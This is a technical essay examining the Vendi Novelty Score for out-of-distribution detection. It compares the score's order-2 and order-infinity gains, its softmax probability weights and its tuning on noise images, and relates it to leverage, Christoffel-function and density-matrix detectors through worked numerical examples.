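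Pasarkar and Dieng present VNS as free of assumptions about neural collapse, and criticise NCI for depending on it. Their claim about VNS is fair for the exact order-2 gain, which is well defined for any spectrum. The rank-one version depends on a dominant direction, but a large class mean is enough to produce one, even without full collapse.

### A class with 1,300 images

The table compares two inputs for a class with $N = 1300$ and $\lambda = 0.7$. One has alignment 0.75, slightly above the class average of 0.7, and the other has alignment 0.4. The table also shows twice the gain from $\mathrm{VS}_\infty$, the Vendi Score that depends only on the largest eigenvalue.

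| Alignment α | Change in log-diversity | Gain (change × 1,300) | 2 − 2α/λ | Twice the VS∞ gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −0.00011 | −0.1434 | −0.1429 | −0.1427 |
| 0.40 | 0.00066 | 0.8553 | 0.8571 | 0.8566 |

The first input makes the class slightly less diverse and the second makes it more diverse. Without the multiplication by $N$, the same alignment in a class half the size would produce a change about twice as large, and small classes would dominate the sum.

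### Order 2 against order infinity

Pasarkar and Dieng use $\mathrm{VS}_2$ for the classes and $\mathrm{VS}_\infty$ for the whole training set, and call the results local and global novelty. The last three columns of the table are almost identical, and the algebra shows why. The order-infinity gain uses the estimate $\hat\lambda' = (N\lambda + \alpha)/(N+1)$ for the new top eigenvalue. Its square is

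$$\hat\lambda'^2 = \frac{N^2\lambda^2 + 2N\lambda\alpha + \alpha^2}{(N+1)^2}.$$

This is the rank-one order-2 expression with $\alpha^2$ in place of 1. Pasarkar and Dieng project the new vector onto $u$ only in the middle term. If they projected it in all three terms, the order-2 gain would be exactly twice the order-infinity gain. Instead, it is lower than that by about $(1-\alpha^2)/(N\lambda^2)$, which is never more than 0.0016 for the example class. The difference is noticeable only when $N\lambda^2$ is small. For example, with 13 images, the same $\lambda$ and an alignment of 0.4, the order-2 gain is 0.69, while twice the order-infinity gain is 0.81.

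Pasarkar and Dieng nevertheless give a reason for preferring order 2 within classes. They ask how quickly the change in log-diversity responds to a small change in alignment, starting from $\alpha = 0$. With $b = 1/(N\lambda)$, the rate is $b$ for order infinity and

$$\frac{2b}{1+b^2} \leq 1$$

for order 2. They argue that the bound stops a few classes with unusual eigenvalues from dominating the sum, while $b$ itself could vary widely.

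This argument doesn't work, at least for the score as they define it. In the example class, $b = 1/910$, about 0.0011. The denominator $1+b^2$ differs from 1 by about one part in a million, so the order-2 rate is almost exactly $2b$ and varies between classes as $b$ does. Even with 13 images, $b$ is only 0.11 and the denominator lowers the rate by about 1%.

The bound is irrelevant however much data there is. A matrix built from $N$ vectors has at most $N$ non-zero eigenvalues, and they sum to 1, so the largest, $\lambda$, is at least $1/N$. Therefore $N\lambda$ is at least 1 and $b$ is at most 1, which rules out the case $b \gg 1$ that Pasarkar and Dieng say order 2 suppresses. The order-infinity rate therefore has the same upper bound, and the order-2 rate is never smaller than the order-infinity rate.

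Multiplying by $N$ removes any remaining protection and leaves rates of about $2/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$. A loose class with $\lambda = 0.35$ therefore responds twice as strongly as one with $\lambda = 0.7$ under either order.

Order 2 still has one practical effect, doubling the class gains relative to the whole-dataset gain. When $g = 0$, doubling every class gain doesn't change the ranking of inputs, so order infinity would work practically as well for classes of this size.

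### What the probability weights contribute

The weights $p_c^\gamma$ look like a way of deciding which class comparisons matter, but they also carry information of their own. Suppose that every class gain were the same constant, so the features said nothing about novelty. The sum would then be that constant times

$$W = \sum_{c \in T_K(x)} p_c(x)^\gamma.$$

For $\gamma$ below 1, $W$ is small when the classifier puts nearly all its probability on one class and large when it spreads the probability out. When $W is taken over all classes, $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log W$ is the Rényi entropy of order $\gamma$, which has the same formula as $\log \mathrm{VS}_q$ with class probabilities in place of eigenvalues. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) defines Rényi entropies of the softmax output as standalone uncertainty scores.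 So with positive class gains, VNS would still flag uncertain predictions even if its feature comparison were uninformative.

The next table gives $W$ for $K = 10$ and the four exponents that Pasarkar and Dieng try.

| Probabilities of the ten likeliest classes | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999991 and nine times 0.000001 | 3.26 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.991 and nine times 0.001 | 5.51 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
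| Ten times 0.1 | 7.94 | 3.16 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

At $\gamma = 1$ the weights are the probabilities themselves, and $W$ contains no information about uncertainty. At $\gamma = 2$ the effect reverses, so for a constant positive gain a confident prediction would count as more novel.

At $\gamma = 0.1$, by contrast, the score is sensitive to very small probabilities. A class with a probability of 0.001 has half the weight of a class with a probability of 1. In the middle row, the nine runners-up carry 82% of the total weight, although the classifier gives them almost no probability. The name "local" novelty is then somewhat misleading, because most of the sum measures how the input relates to classes other than the predicted one.

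This weighting comes from *GEN*, a detector that uses only the classifier's probabilities. In it, Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023) sum $p_c^\gamma(1-p_c)^\gamma$ over the most likely classes. Training rewards a classifier for putting all its probability on the correct class, so they expect predictions for known inputs to come close to this ideal, and a small exponent magnifies slight departures from it. VNS leaves out the factor $(1-p_c)^\gamma$. As a result, the weight of the predicted class hardly changes between the first two rows of the table, and nearly all the sensitivity to uncertainty comes from the other likely classes.

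$W$ is limited to the $K$ most likely classes because of the same sensitivity. With 1,000 classes and $\gamma = 0.1$, 990 classes with a probability of one in a million each would add about 249 to $W$, far more than the ten most likely classes together. Small random differences among those 990 probabilities could then change how the inputs rank. Liu and colleagues found that the 100 most likely of ImageNet's 1,000 classes were enough, and that $\gamma = 0.1$ worked well across the networks they tried.

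To see how the gains and weights combine, take $\gamma = 0.1$, $K = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.7$ for every class. Suppose a known image has alignment 0.75 with one class and 0.4 with the other nine, while a novel image has alignment 0.4 with all ten.

| Input | Confident (0.991 on one class) | Unsure (0.1 on each class) |
|---|---|---|
| Known image | 3.72 | 6.01 |
| Novel image | 4.72 | 6.81 |

Within each column, the feature comparison makes the novel image score 0.8 to 1.0 higher than the known one. Moving from a confident to an unsure prediction adds more than 2, so an unsure prediction on a known image scores higher than a confident prediction on a novel one. These alignments are invented, and in real data the two signals will often agree, but the example shows that the classifier's uncertainty can outweigh the change in diversity that VNS is named after.

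The product has an advantage over a plain uncertainty score because it lets VNS accept an input that fits two known classes equally well. With an entropy score, that ambiguity would count as evidence that the input is out-of-distribution. Suppose an image is ambiguous between two similar dog breeds and has alignment 0.75 with both. Both gains are then negative, and splitting the probability evenly between the breeds lowers the score slightly, from $-0.14$ for one certain class to $-0.27$ (counting only those two classes).

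Earlier evidence suggested that multiplying the two kinds of information helps. Liu and colleagues multiplied GEN by the length of the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the training data. On the BiT network, the average AUROC was 80.0% for GEN alone, 84.1% for the feature length alone and 91.6% for the product. On a Swin transformer, the figures were 91.5%, 92.8% and 93.8%. Their feature term uses a single reference set, whereas VNS has a separate gain for each class.

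The weights also depend on the length of the feature vector, which the gains ignore. The gains use vectors scaled to length 1, but the classifier computes its probabilities from the unscaled vector. A shorter vector usually gives smaller differences between logits and so a less confident prediction, which raises $W$. Liu and Qin report that novel inputs tend to have shorter feature vectors than known ones, so this indirect use of length probably helps.

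### The whole-dataset term

For the whole training set, Pasarkar and Dieng use the order-infinity gain, which is close to $1 - \alpha/\lambda$, using the top eigenvector and eigenvalue of the full matrix. Subtracting this gain takes away some of an input's novelty if the input is also unusual for the dataset as a whole. Earlier detectors based on likelihoods had benefited from a similar background correction, even though it seems backwards. Pasarkar and Dieng found that the subtraction doesn't always help, so they made it optional through $g$.

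Setting $g = 1$ can change the detector a lot or very little, depending on $K$ and $\gamma$, because the class weights do not add up to a fixed total. With $K = 1$ and a confident prediction, the class term is a single gain with a weight of about 1, so the correction is of similar size. With $K = 100$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and 99 runners-up that each have a probability of 0.0001, the weights add up to about 40. Raising every class gain by 0.1 would then raise the score by about 4, whereas raising the whole-dataset gain by 0.1 would lower it by only 0.1. A continuous coefficient, or weights scaled to add up to 1, would make the correction easier to control.

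### Choosing K, γ and g on noise images

Pasarkar and Dieng choose $K$, $\gamma$ and $g$ without using real OOD images. They mix images from the training data with artificial images whose pixels are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They try 1%, 2.5%, 5% and 10% of the number of classes for $K$, the values 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 for $\gamma$, and both values of $g$, and keep whichever of the 32 combinations has the highest AUROC. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so 10% gives one class and the smaller percentages give less than one. Taken literally, the search therefore has only one usable value of $K$, and VNS uses only the predicted class.

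The procedure follows Liu and Qin, who used the same kind of noise to choose the strength of NCI's length term from four values. Random noise looks nothing like the photographs of unknown species or objects that a deployed classifier would meet, and Pasarkar and Dieng list this as a limitation. Many combinations may well separate noise from photographs almost perfectly, and tiny differences would then decide which one is chosen. The known images in the mix also come from the training data, on which classifiers tend to be more confident than on new images.

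The standard deviation of the noise must also be chosen. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) points out that earlier work had left open how to choose it, and compares several values by repeatedly generating validation sets. Pasarkar and Dieng fix it at 1.

There is some evidence that artificial data can be good enough for choosing the number of classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a detector that, like VNS, uses only the most likely classes. The number chosen on artificial OOD data agreed closely with the number chosen on several real OOD datasets. But that artificial data came from information about the known classes, which makes it a more realistic test than pixel noise. In one experiment, the best number was 195 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, roughly double the largest value in the VNS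 search.

The search range may also reflect indirect knowledge of real OOD data. Liu and colleagues chose $\gamma = 0.1$ and 100 classes after examining results on four OOD test sets, three of which are also in the ImageNet benchmark for VNS. Pasarkar and Dieng's grid for ImageNet includes both values. Such knowledge would help much less than tuning VNS directly on the test sets, but it means the noise images may not fully explain the detector's settings.

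### Memory and running time

The method computes the top eigenvector and eigenvalue of each class once, before deployment, and doesn't need the training images after that. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the 1,000 eigenvectors have 2,048 entries each and take up about 8 megabytes at four bytes per entry. Storing the full class matrices for the exact order-2 gain would take about 17 gigabytes, or roughly half that if the software stored only one triangle of each symmetric matrix.

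Pasarkar and Dieng report that scoring each new input takes $O(CD)$ operations, where $C$ is the number of classes and $D$ the number of features. For ResNet-50, this is about 2 million multiplications, the same as for the classifier's last layer, compared with roughly 4 billion for the whole network. The sum only requires the gains of the $K$ most likely classes, so the actual number can be lower, at about 200,000 multiplications for $K = 100$. The exact order-2 gain would require about 4 million multiplications for each class. NCI takes less computation than VNS because it compares the input with only one class.

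Pasarkar and Dieng compare the computation VNS needs with $O(CD^2)$ for detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance, which would be 2,048 times as much. This overstates the difference for the versions they test, where all classes share one covariance matrix. An implementation can apply that matrix to the input once and then compare the result with each class mean, which takes $O(D^2 + CD)$ operations. For ResNet-50 this is about 6 million multiplications, or three times as many as VNS needs with all 1,000 classes. A relative version that also uses a covariance matrix for the whole dataset needs about 4 million more.

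## How do volume scores differ from the largest eigenvalue?

The largest eigenvalue measures how much of the reference set's energy lies along one direction. A volume score uses the product of all the eigenvalues, so it also depends on directions in which known inputs have little energy. It can separate two inputs that align equally with the top eigenvector. The extra information comes mostly from the smallest eigenvalues, which are the hardest to estimate.

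### The determinant as a squared volume

Add up the tables $hh^\top$ over the reference set instead of averaging them, and add a small multiple of the identity matrix:

$$A = \sum_{i=1}^N h_i h_i^\top + rI = N\rho + rI.$$

The constant $r$ is the ridge. The matrix $A$ defines an ellipsoid with one axis along each eigenvector. Half the length of each axis is the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue, so the ellipsoid is long in directions where the reference vectors have a lot of energy and short in the others. Its volume is proportional to the product of these half-lengths. The determinant of $A$ is the product of the eigenvalues, so it equals the squared volume up to a constant factor that depends only on the number of features.

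For the four-vector reference set with $r = 0$, the eigenvalues of $A$ are $4 \times 0.74 = 2.96$ and $4 \times 0.26 = 1.04$. A new vector along $u$ raises the first to 3.96 and multiplies the determinant by 1.34. A new vector along $w$ raises the second to 2.04 and multiplies the determinant by 1.96, so the same unit of energy adds more volume along the ellipsoid's shorter axis.

For a vector in any direction, let $z = A^{-1/2}h$ and write

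$$A + hh^\top = A^{1/2}\,(I + zz^\top)\,A^{1/2}.$$

The middle matrix leaves every direction perpendicular to $z$ unchanged and stretches $z$ itself by a factor of $1 + z^\top z$. Its determinant is therefore $1 + z^\top z$, which gives

$$\det(A + hh^\top) = \det(A)\,(1 + h^\top A^{-1} h).$$

The volume gain is $N$ times the change in the log-determinant. Without a ridge, $A^{-1} = \rho^{-1}/N$, and the gain is

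$$N \log\Big(1 + \frac{\ell}{N}\Big), \qquad \ell = h^\top\rho^{-1}h = \sum_i \frac{\alpha_i}{\lambda_i}.$$

The quantity $\ell$ is the leverage of the input. The gain increases with $\ell$, so the two rank inputs in the same order, and they are nearly equal when $\ell$ is much smaller than $N$. The average of $\alpha_i$ over the reference set is $\lambda_i$, so each direction contributes 1 to the average leverage, however small its eigenvalue. The average leverage of the reference items is therefore $D$, the number of features.

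### Four inputs under both scores

For $\rho = \mathrm{diag}(0.90, 0.09, 0.01)$, the average leverage is 3. The table compares four inputs by their squared components along the three axes.

| Input | Squared components | Top-eigenvalue gain | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0 | 3 |
| Rare direction | 0.90, 0, 0.10 | 0 | 11 |
| Half off the main axis | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.44 | 6.1 |
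| On the main axis | 1, 0, 0 | −0.11 | 1.1 |

The top-eigenvalue gain, $1 - \alpha/0.9$, depends only on how much energy lies off the main axis, so it can't distinguish the first two inputs, which both have 90% of their energy on that axis. The volume also depends on where the remaining energy lies. The rare-direction input has its other 10% on the third axis, where the average reference item has only 1%, and this contributes 10 of its 11 units of leverage.

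With many features, the two scores can disagree in the other direction. Suppose there are 2,048 features, the second eigenvalue is 0.05 and an input lies entirely along the second eigenvector. Its top-eigenvalue gain is 1, the highest possible, but its leverage is only $1/0.05 = 20$, far below the average of 2,048. The input has 20 times the usual energy in one direction but none in the other 2,047, each of which contributes 1 to the leverage of an average reference item. A volume score can therefore be low even when an input deviates greatly along a direction that is common in known data.

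### Why the determinant needs a ridge

A ResNet-50 class on ImageNet has fewer images than features, so some of its eigenvalues are zero. Its determinant is therefore zero, and adding one more image leaves it at zero. Zhouyin and Liu (2021), in *Understanding Neural Networks with Logarithm Determinant Entropy Estimator*, point out that strongly correlated features cause the same problem. To fix it, they add independent noise to the features, which adds a constant to every eigenvalue. The ridge does the same and gives each flat direction of the ellipsoid a small thickness.

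With $\delta = r/N$, the leverage becomes

$$h^\top(\rho + \delta I)^{-1}h = \sum_i \frac{\alpha_i}{\lambda_i + \delta}.$$

The choice of $\delta$ affects the ranking as well as the scale:

| δ | Typical | Rare direction | Half off the main axis | On the main axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 11 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

The rare-direction input stops being the most novel once the ridge $\delta$ exceeds about 0.0125, which is slightly more than the smallest eigenvalue. A ridge makes the score insensitive to differences between eigenvalues that are much smaller than $\delta$.

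The two extremes are instructive. If $\rho$ has zero eigenvalues and $\delta$ is tiny, any energy outside the span of the reference vectors counts $1/\delta$ times, and the score ranks inputs almost entirely by that energy. If $\delta$ is much larger than every eigenvalue, the sum is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\delta} - \frac{h^\top\rho\,h}{\delta^2}.$$

A log-determinant detector with a large ridge may behave like an order-2 score, because it ranks inputs as more novel when $h^\top\rho\,h$ is lower, exactly as the order-2 Vendi gain does.

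### The Christoffel function

Lasserre and Pauwels (2016), in *Sorting out typicality with the inverse moment matrix SOS polynomial*, arrived at leverage through polynomial theory. They replace a data point $x$ with the list $v(x)$ of all products of its coordinates up to some degree. For two coordinates and degree 2, the list is $1, x_1, x_2, x_1^2, x_1x_2, x_2^2$. They average $vv^\top$ over the data to get a moment matrix $M$, and score each point by $v^\top M^{-1}v$, which is leverage with polynomial terms in place of network features. At degree 1, the score equals 1 plus the squared Mahalanobis distance. At higher degrees, its contours can follow curved clouds of points, such as a ring.

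The reciprocal of the score is the Christoffel function, which explains why outliers score highly. In the notation for feature vectors,

$$\frac{1}{h^\top\rho^{-1}h} = \min_{w^\top h = 1} w^\top\rho\,w.$$

For polynomial features, the right side is the smallest average squared value over the data of any polynomial that equals 1 at the new point. If the new point is far from the data, a polynomial can equal 1 there and stay near 0 on the data, so the minimum is small and the score is large. If the new point is inside a dense cloud, a polynomial of low degree can't fall fast enough to be near 0 at the neighbouring points, so the minimum is larger and the score is smaller.

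Turning the formula upside down gives a direct comparison with the largest eigenvalue:

$$h^\top\rho^{-1}h = \max_w \frac{(w^\top h)^2}{w^\top\rho\,w}.$$

The fraction compares the new input's energy along $w$ with the average energy of the reference items along $w$. The top-eigenvalue gain uses this fraction only for $w = u$, where it equals $\alpha/\lambda$. Leverage uses the direction that makes the fraction largest.

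Lasserre and Pauwels also prove that their score doesn't change when the same invertible linear map and shift are applied to all the data, so it doesn't matter if one feature is in metres and another in millimetres. The largest eigenvalue lacks this property, and their score loses it when a ridge is added. On a standard dataset for detecting network intrusions, their score performed about as well as methods designed for that task.

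*Cost Trade-offs in Matrix Inversion Updates for Streaming Outlier Detection*, by Grivet and Travé-Massuyès (2026), describes what happens as the polynomial degree increases. The score grows at least exponentially at points outside the region that the data occupy, and at most polynomially inside it. Their subject is streaming data, where a detector adds each new normal item to its reference set and must update the inverse matrix. For one item, the Sherman-Morrison formula does this without a fresh inversion:

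$$(A + hh^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}hh^\top A^{-1}}{1 + h^\top A^{-1}h}.$$

The denominator is the factor by which the determinant grows, so computing the update also gives the volume gain. Grivet and Travé-Massuyès count about 17 million operations to update a matrix with 2,048 rows, compared with about 7 billion for a new inversion. They recommend this formula for single items, a related formula for small batches, and a new inversion for batches that are large relative to the matrix.

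The polynomial version becomes impractical with many features. Going from degree 1 to degree 2 with 2,048 features increases the number of polynomial terms from 2,049 to about 2.1 million, and the matrix has one row for each. Researchers have tried several ways around this:

- Askari, Yang and El Ghaoui (2018), in *Kernel-based Outlier Detection using the Inverse Christoffel Function*, add a ridge and rewrite the score in terms of similarities between items, so the matrix size depends on the number of items instead. They show that $\delta$ times the ridge score equals the smallest value of a reconstruction error plus a penalty. The error is the squared distance between the new vector and a combination of the reference vectors, and the penalty discourages large coefficients. An input is novel if the reference items can't reproduce it cheaply.
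- Grivet, Henrion and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Anomaly Detection via a Univariate Christoffel Function*, compute the squared distances from the new input to all reference items and apply the Christoffel function to this list of single numbers. The score depends on how unusual a distance of zero would be in that list. The matrix then has only about seven to nine rows, but each new input requires a pass over the whole reference set.
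- Billet, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues (2026), in *CLOE*, train a small network to compress the data first, and include the Christoffel score of the compressed data in the training objective.

Askari and colleagues tested their method on 15 datasets using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. A version that refits after removing the most unusual 40% of items averaged 0.522, a small advantage over the 0.514 for the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour. Without the refit, their polynomial version scored 0.511. The univariate method has broader support, with higher average precision than 14 other detectors on 47 datasets.

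CLOE outperformed several standard detectors on 15 tabular datasets, but only 20% of each batch can influence training through the part of its objective that averages the score over the whole batch. CLOE builds the moment matrix from the other 80%, and the average score over those items always equals the number of polynomial terms, whatever the compression network does.

### Refitting a network's last layer

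In the predictive normalised maximum likelihood method, leverage measures how much one more training example could change a classifier. *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bibas, Feder and Hassner, 2021) applies the method to a network's last layer. In principle, the method adds the new input to the training set with one possible label, such as "cat", refits the layer and records the probability that the refitted layer gives to that label. It repeats this for every other label, starting from the original training set each time. If the input can't change the fit, the recorded probabilities are the original ones and add up to 1. If refitting can accommodate several labels, the sum is greater than 1. The logarithm of the sum is the regret, and a high regret marks the input as novel.

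No refitting is necessary in practice, because Bibas and colleagues derive a closed formula. If $p_i$ is the original probability of class $i$, the regret is

$$\Gamma = \log \sum_i \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_i^{\kappa}(1-p_i)}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{h^\top A^{-1}h}{1 + h^\top A^{-1}h}.$$

The determinant formula gives $\kappa = 1 - \det(A)/\det(A + hh^\top)$, so $\kappa$ is the share of the new squared volume that the input adds. If an input has no leverage, $\kappa$ and the regret are both zero.

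Like VNS, this score combines feature geometry with the classifier's uncertainty. If a ten-class classifier confidently gives one class a probability of 0.991 and each of the others 0.001, the regret is 0.009 at $\kappa = 0.1$ and 0.24 at $\kappa = 0.5$. If it gives every class 0.1, the regret is 0.20 at $\kappa = 0.1$ and 0.96 at $\kappa = 0.5$. The uncertain prediction with low leverage therefore scores about the same as the confident one with high leverage.

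Bibas and colleagues scale all feature vectors to length 1 because novel inputs have shorter vectors, which would otherwise lower their regret. They tested the method on 74 pairs of known and novel datasets. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, with house numbers as the novel images, replacing plain confidence with their score raised the AUROC from 82.6% to 96.2% on a DenseNet and from 79.3% to 90.9% on a ResNet-34. The largest improvement was on images of random noise, where the DenseNet's AUROC rose from 30.6% to 100%. For networks already trained with another method, Energy, using OOD data, the score matched or improved the AUROC in 14 of 16 pairs, in one case raising it from 71.4% to 87.0%.

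These results show that adding leverage to a classifier's confidence can improve detection a lot, but most of the tests were easy by later standards. Many of the novel images were noise, or photographs of scenes cropped or resized to 32 by 32 pixels. None of the reported tests pairs CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, which OpenOOD uses as a near-OOD test.

The method has no ridge term, so if the training features don't span the whole space, any input with a nonzero component outside their span has $\kappa = 1$, however small that component is. All such inputs have the same volume term, so only the classifier's probabilities can rank them.

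### The cost of encoding a new input

Volume also determines how many bits it takes to store feature vectors approximately. Suppose a code may reproduce each vector with an average squared error of $\varepsilon^2$. Zhouyin and Liu explain the resulting formula as a ratio of volumes. Divide the volume of the region the data occupy by the volume of a small sphere that represents the allowed error. The result is roughly the number of spheres that fill the region, and its logarithm is the number of bits needed to say which sphere a vector lies in:

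$$R = \tfrac12\log_2\det\Big(I + \frac{D}{\varepsilon^2}\rho\Big).$$

*RD-DPP* (2023), a method for selecting diverse training data, uses the same coding rate. The allowed error sets the ridge, with $\delta = \varepsilon^2/D$, so the ridge can be read as the level of detail below which differences between vectors don't matter.

A code for $N$ vectors takes about $NR$ bits, leaving aside the cost of describing the code itself. If the code adapts to one more vector, the total rises by approximately

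$$R + \frac{1}{2\ln 2}\Big(h^\top(\rho+\delta I)^{-1}h - \text{the reference average}\Big).$$

Encoding the new input takes the usual $R$ bits, plus more if its leverage is unusually high or minus some if it is unusually low. In the three-axis example with $\delta = 0.001$, the typical input takes 9.9 bits and the rare-direction input takes 15.1. The input that lies half off the main axis takes 12.2 bits, and the one on the main axis takes 8.6.

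### One formula for every order

A single formula connects leverage with the Vendi gains. The logarithm of the Vendi Score of order $q$ is $\frac{1}{1-q}\log\mathrm{Tr}(\rho^q)$. Adding one input changes $\rho$ by $(hh^\top - \rho)/(N+1)$, and to first order this changes $\mathrm{Tr}(\rho^q)$ by

$$\frac{q}{N+1}\big(h^\top\rho^{q-1}h - \mathrm{Tr}(\rho^q)\big).$$

Dividing by $\mathrm{Tr}(\rho^q)$ gives the change in its logarithm. Multiplying by $N/(1-q)$ then gives the novelty gain for large $N$:

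$$G_q = \frac{q}{1-q}\left(\frac{h^\top\rho^{q-1}h}{\mathrm{Tr}(\rho^q)} - 1\right), \qquad h^\top\rho^{q-1}h = \sum_i \lambda_i^{q-1}\alpha_i.$$

Each direction's weight is its eigenvalue raised to the power $q-1$. At $q = 2$ the weight is the eigenvalue, and the formula becomes $2 - 2h^\top\rho\,h/\mathrm{Tr}(\rho^2)$. As $q$ grows, the largest eigenvalue dominates both the numerator and the denominator. Their ratio tends to $\alpha/\lambda$ and the factor in front tends to $-1$, so the formula becomes $1 - \alpha/\lambda$. Pasarkar and Dieng use these two gains. At $q = 1$ the limit is $\sum_i \alpha_i\log(1/\lambda_i)$ minus the entropy of the eigenvalues, so the weight grows only logarithmically as an eigenvalue shrinks.

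The corresponding gain for the log-determinant of $\rho$ is

$$G_{\det} = h^\top\rho^{-1}h - D.$$

Leverage has weights $1/\lambda_i$, which is the general pattern at $q = 0$. The Vendi Score of order 0 counts the non-zero eigenvalues, so its gain is zero when $\rho$ has full rank. But for small positive $q$, the gain $G_q$ is close to $q\,G_{\det}/D$ and ranks inputs almost as leverage does.

| Input | q = ∞ | q = 2 | q = 1 | Log-determinant |
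|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare direction | 0 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 8 |
| Half off the main axis | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 3.1 |
| On the main axis | −0.11 | −0.20 | −0.25 | −1.9 |

The rare-direction input becomes the most novel only when $q$ falls below about 0.36. Even the exact order-2 gain, which uses all the eigenvalues, barely distinguishes this input from a typical one. Using the whole spectrum is therefore not enough to make a score sensitive to rare directions, because sensitivity depends more on the weights.

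The expansion assumes that one input changes each eigenvalue by a small fraction of its value, so $\alpha_i$ must be much smaller than $N\lambda_i$ wherever small eigenvalues matter. Suppose $N = 1300$, one eigenvalue is $10^{-6}$ and an input has 1% of its energy in that direction. This direction alone gives a leverage of 10,000, but $N\log(1 + \ell/N)$ is only about 2,800. For the log-determinant, the error doesn't affect the ranking, because the exact gain still increases with $\ell$. For other orders below 1, the error may change the ranking. With an eigenvalue of exactly zero, the formula gives an infinite gain at $q = 1$, but the true gain is finite and grows like $\log N$. At $q = 2$, small eigenvalues cause no problem. At $q = \infty$, the formula fails only when the top two eigenvalues are too close.

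### The price of small eigenvalues

The directions that make a volume score distinctive are also the ones about which the data provide the least information. In the three-axis example, if better estimates changed the two smaller eigenvalues from 0.09 and 0.01 to 0.08 and 0.02, the leverage of the rare-direction input would fall from 11 to 6. The leverage of the input half off the main axis would rise from 6.1 to 6.8, reversing their ranking. The top-eigenvalue gains would stay the same.

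Estimates of small eigenvalues also tend to be too low, because their eigenvectors are the directions in which this particular sample happens to have the least energy. Let $a = h^\top A^{-1}h$ be the score of a reference item, with no ridge. By the Sherman-Morrison formula, if we remove the item from the set and score it again, its score becomes $a/(1-a)$. For a ViT-B/16 class with 768 features and 1,300 images, $a$ averages $768/1300 = 0.59$, and the score after removal averages at least 1.44, about 2.4 times as much. An ordinary image of the class therefore looks more than twice as novel merely because it wasn't in the reference set. Setting the threshold on held-out images corrects the average, but it can't remove the noise in the ranking.

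The problem nearly disappears when all classes form one reference set. With 1.3 million images, $a$ averages about 0.0006 and removal hardly changes it. Bibas and colleagues pool the classes this way, although a pooled matrix can't show that an input is unusual for its own class. The weights can still be extreme. In a DenseNet trained on house numbers, they found that the eigenvalues fell about a thousandfold after the first 50, so leverage gives energy in the later directions roughly a thousand times the weight, whether it comes from a new kind of object or from noise.

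Detectors that judge a group of inputs together have a similar drawback. Abolfazli, Zaeri Amirani and colleagues (2024) prove in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Maximum Entropy Coding* that the smallest shift a test can detect grows almost in proportion to the number of statistics it uses. They recommend combining simple and complex tests, with a penalty for complexity.

Pasarkar and Dieng's tests with more eigenvalues don't show whether the benefits of a volume score would outweigh this drawback. Keeping 5, 10 or 50 eigenvalues per class changed the average AUROC by at most 0.11 percentage points on each of three ImageNet models, but those tests used order-2 weights, which suppress small eigenvalues. A fair comparison would replace the class gains in VNS with ridge leverages, keep the probability weights the same, and vary the ridge and the number of images per class.

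## Is the score a likelihood or a distance under another name?

Pasarkar and Dieng present VNS as a new kind of detector that "does not require density modeling". Density-based detectors estimate how densely the known data populate each region of feature space and flag inputs that fall in sparse regions. If a diversity score always ranks inputs in the same order as some density estimate, the two have the same AUROC, even if they are derived differently. Within a single class, the exact order-2 gain ranks inputs in the same order as a density estimate, and its rank-one version does so almost exactly.

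### The squared cosine as a kernel

A kernel density estimate places a bump, called a kernel, on every reference item and averages the heights of all the bumps at the new point. The exact order-2 gain depends on the new input only through

$$h^\top\rho\,h = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (h_i^\top h)^2,$$

which has exactly this form. The kernel is the squared cosine. It equals 1 at the reference item, 0.5 at an angle of 45 degrees and 0 at a right angle. Its average over all directions is $1/D$, so $D\,h^\top\rho\,h$ is a proper probability density relative to the uniform distribution on the sphere. In the four-vector reference set, this density is 1.48 along $u$ and 0.52 along $w$, compared with 1 everywhere for uniformly spread data.

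The gain falls whenever $h^\top\rho\,h$ rises, so it ranks inputs in exactly the reverse order of this density estimate. The gain's divisor, $\mathrm{Tr}(\rho^2)$, is proportional to the estimate's average over the reference items.

This density estimate is very blurry. Close to a reference item, the squared cosine falls off like a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 41 degrees. Users of ordinary kernel density estimates narrow the kernel as they collect more data, so that the estimate approaches the true density. The squared cosine has a fixed width, which saves users from choosing one but keeps the estimate heavily smoothed even with unlimited data.

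### Density matrices with an adjustable kernel

Several detectors from the Universidad Nacional de Colombia use the same identity openly to estimate densities. Useche, Bustos-Brinez and colleagues (2023), in *Quantum density estimation with density matrices*, replace each data point $x$ with a list $\phi(x)$ of $F$ random Fourier features. Each entry is the cosine of $\omega^\top x + b$ for a random frequency vector $\omega$ and a random offset $b$, and they scale the list to length 1. The inner product of two such lists approximates a Gaussian kernel. With $\rho$ as the average of $\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$, the result is

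$$\phi(x)^\top\rho\,\phi(x) = \frac1N\sum_i\big(\phi(x_i)^\top\phi(x)\big)^2 \approx \frac1N\sum_i e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the width of the bumps and is unrelated to the exponent in VNS. Dividing by a constant gives an ordinary Gaussian kernel density estimate. The usual version compares each new point with all $N$ stored points, whereas the matrix version takes about $F^2$ operations however large $N$ is. More Fourier features improve the approximation. Useche and colleagues ran the method on a quantum computer, but the formula works just as well on an ordinary one.

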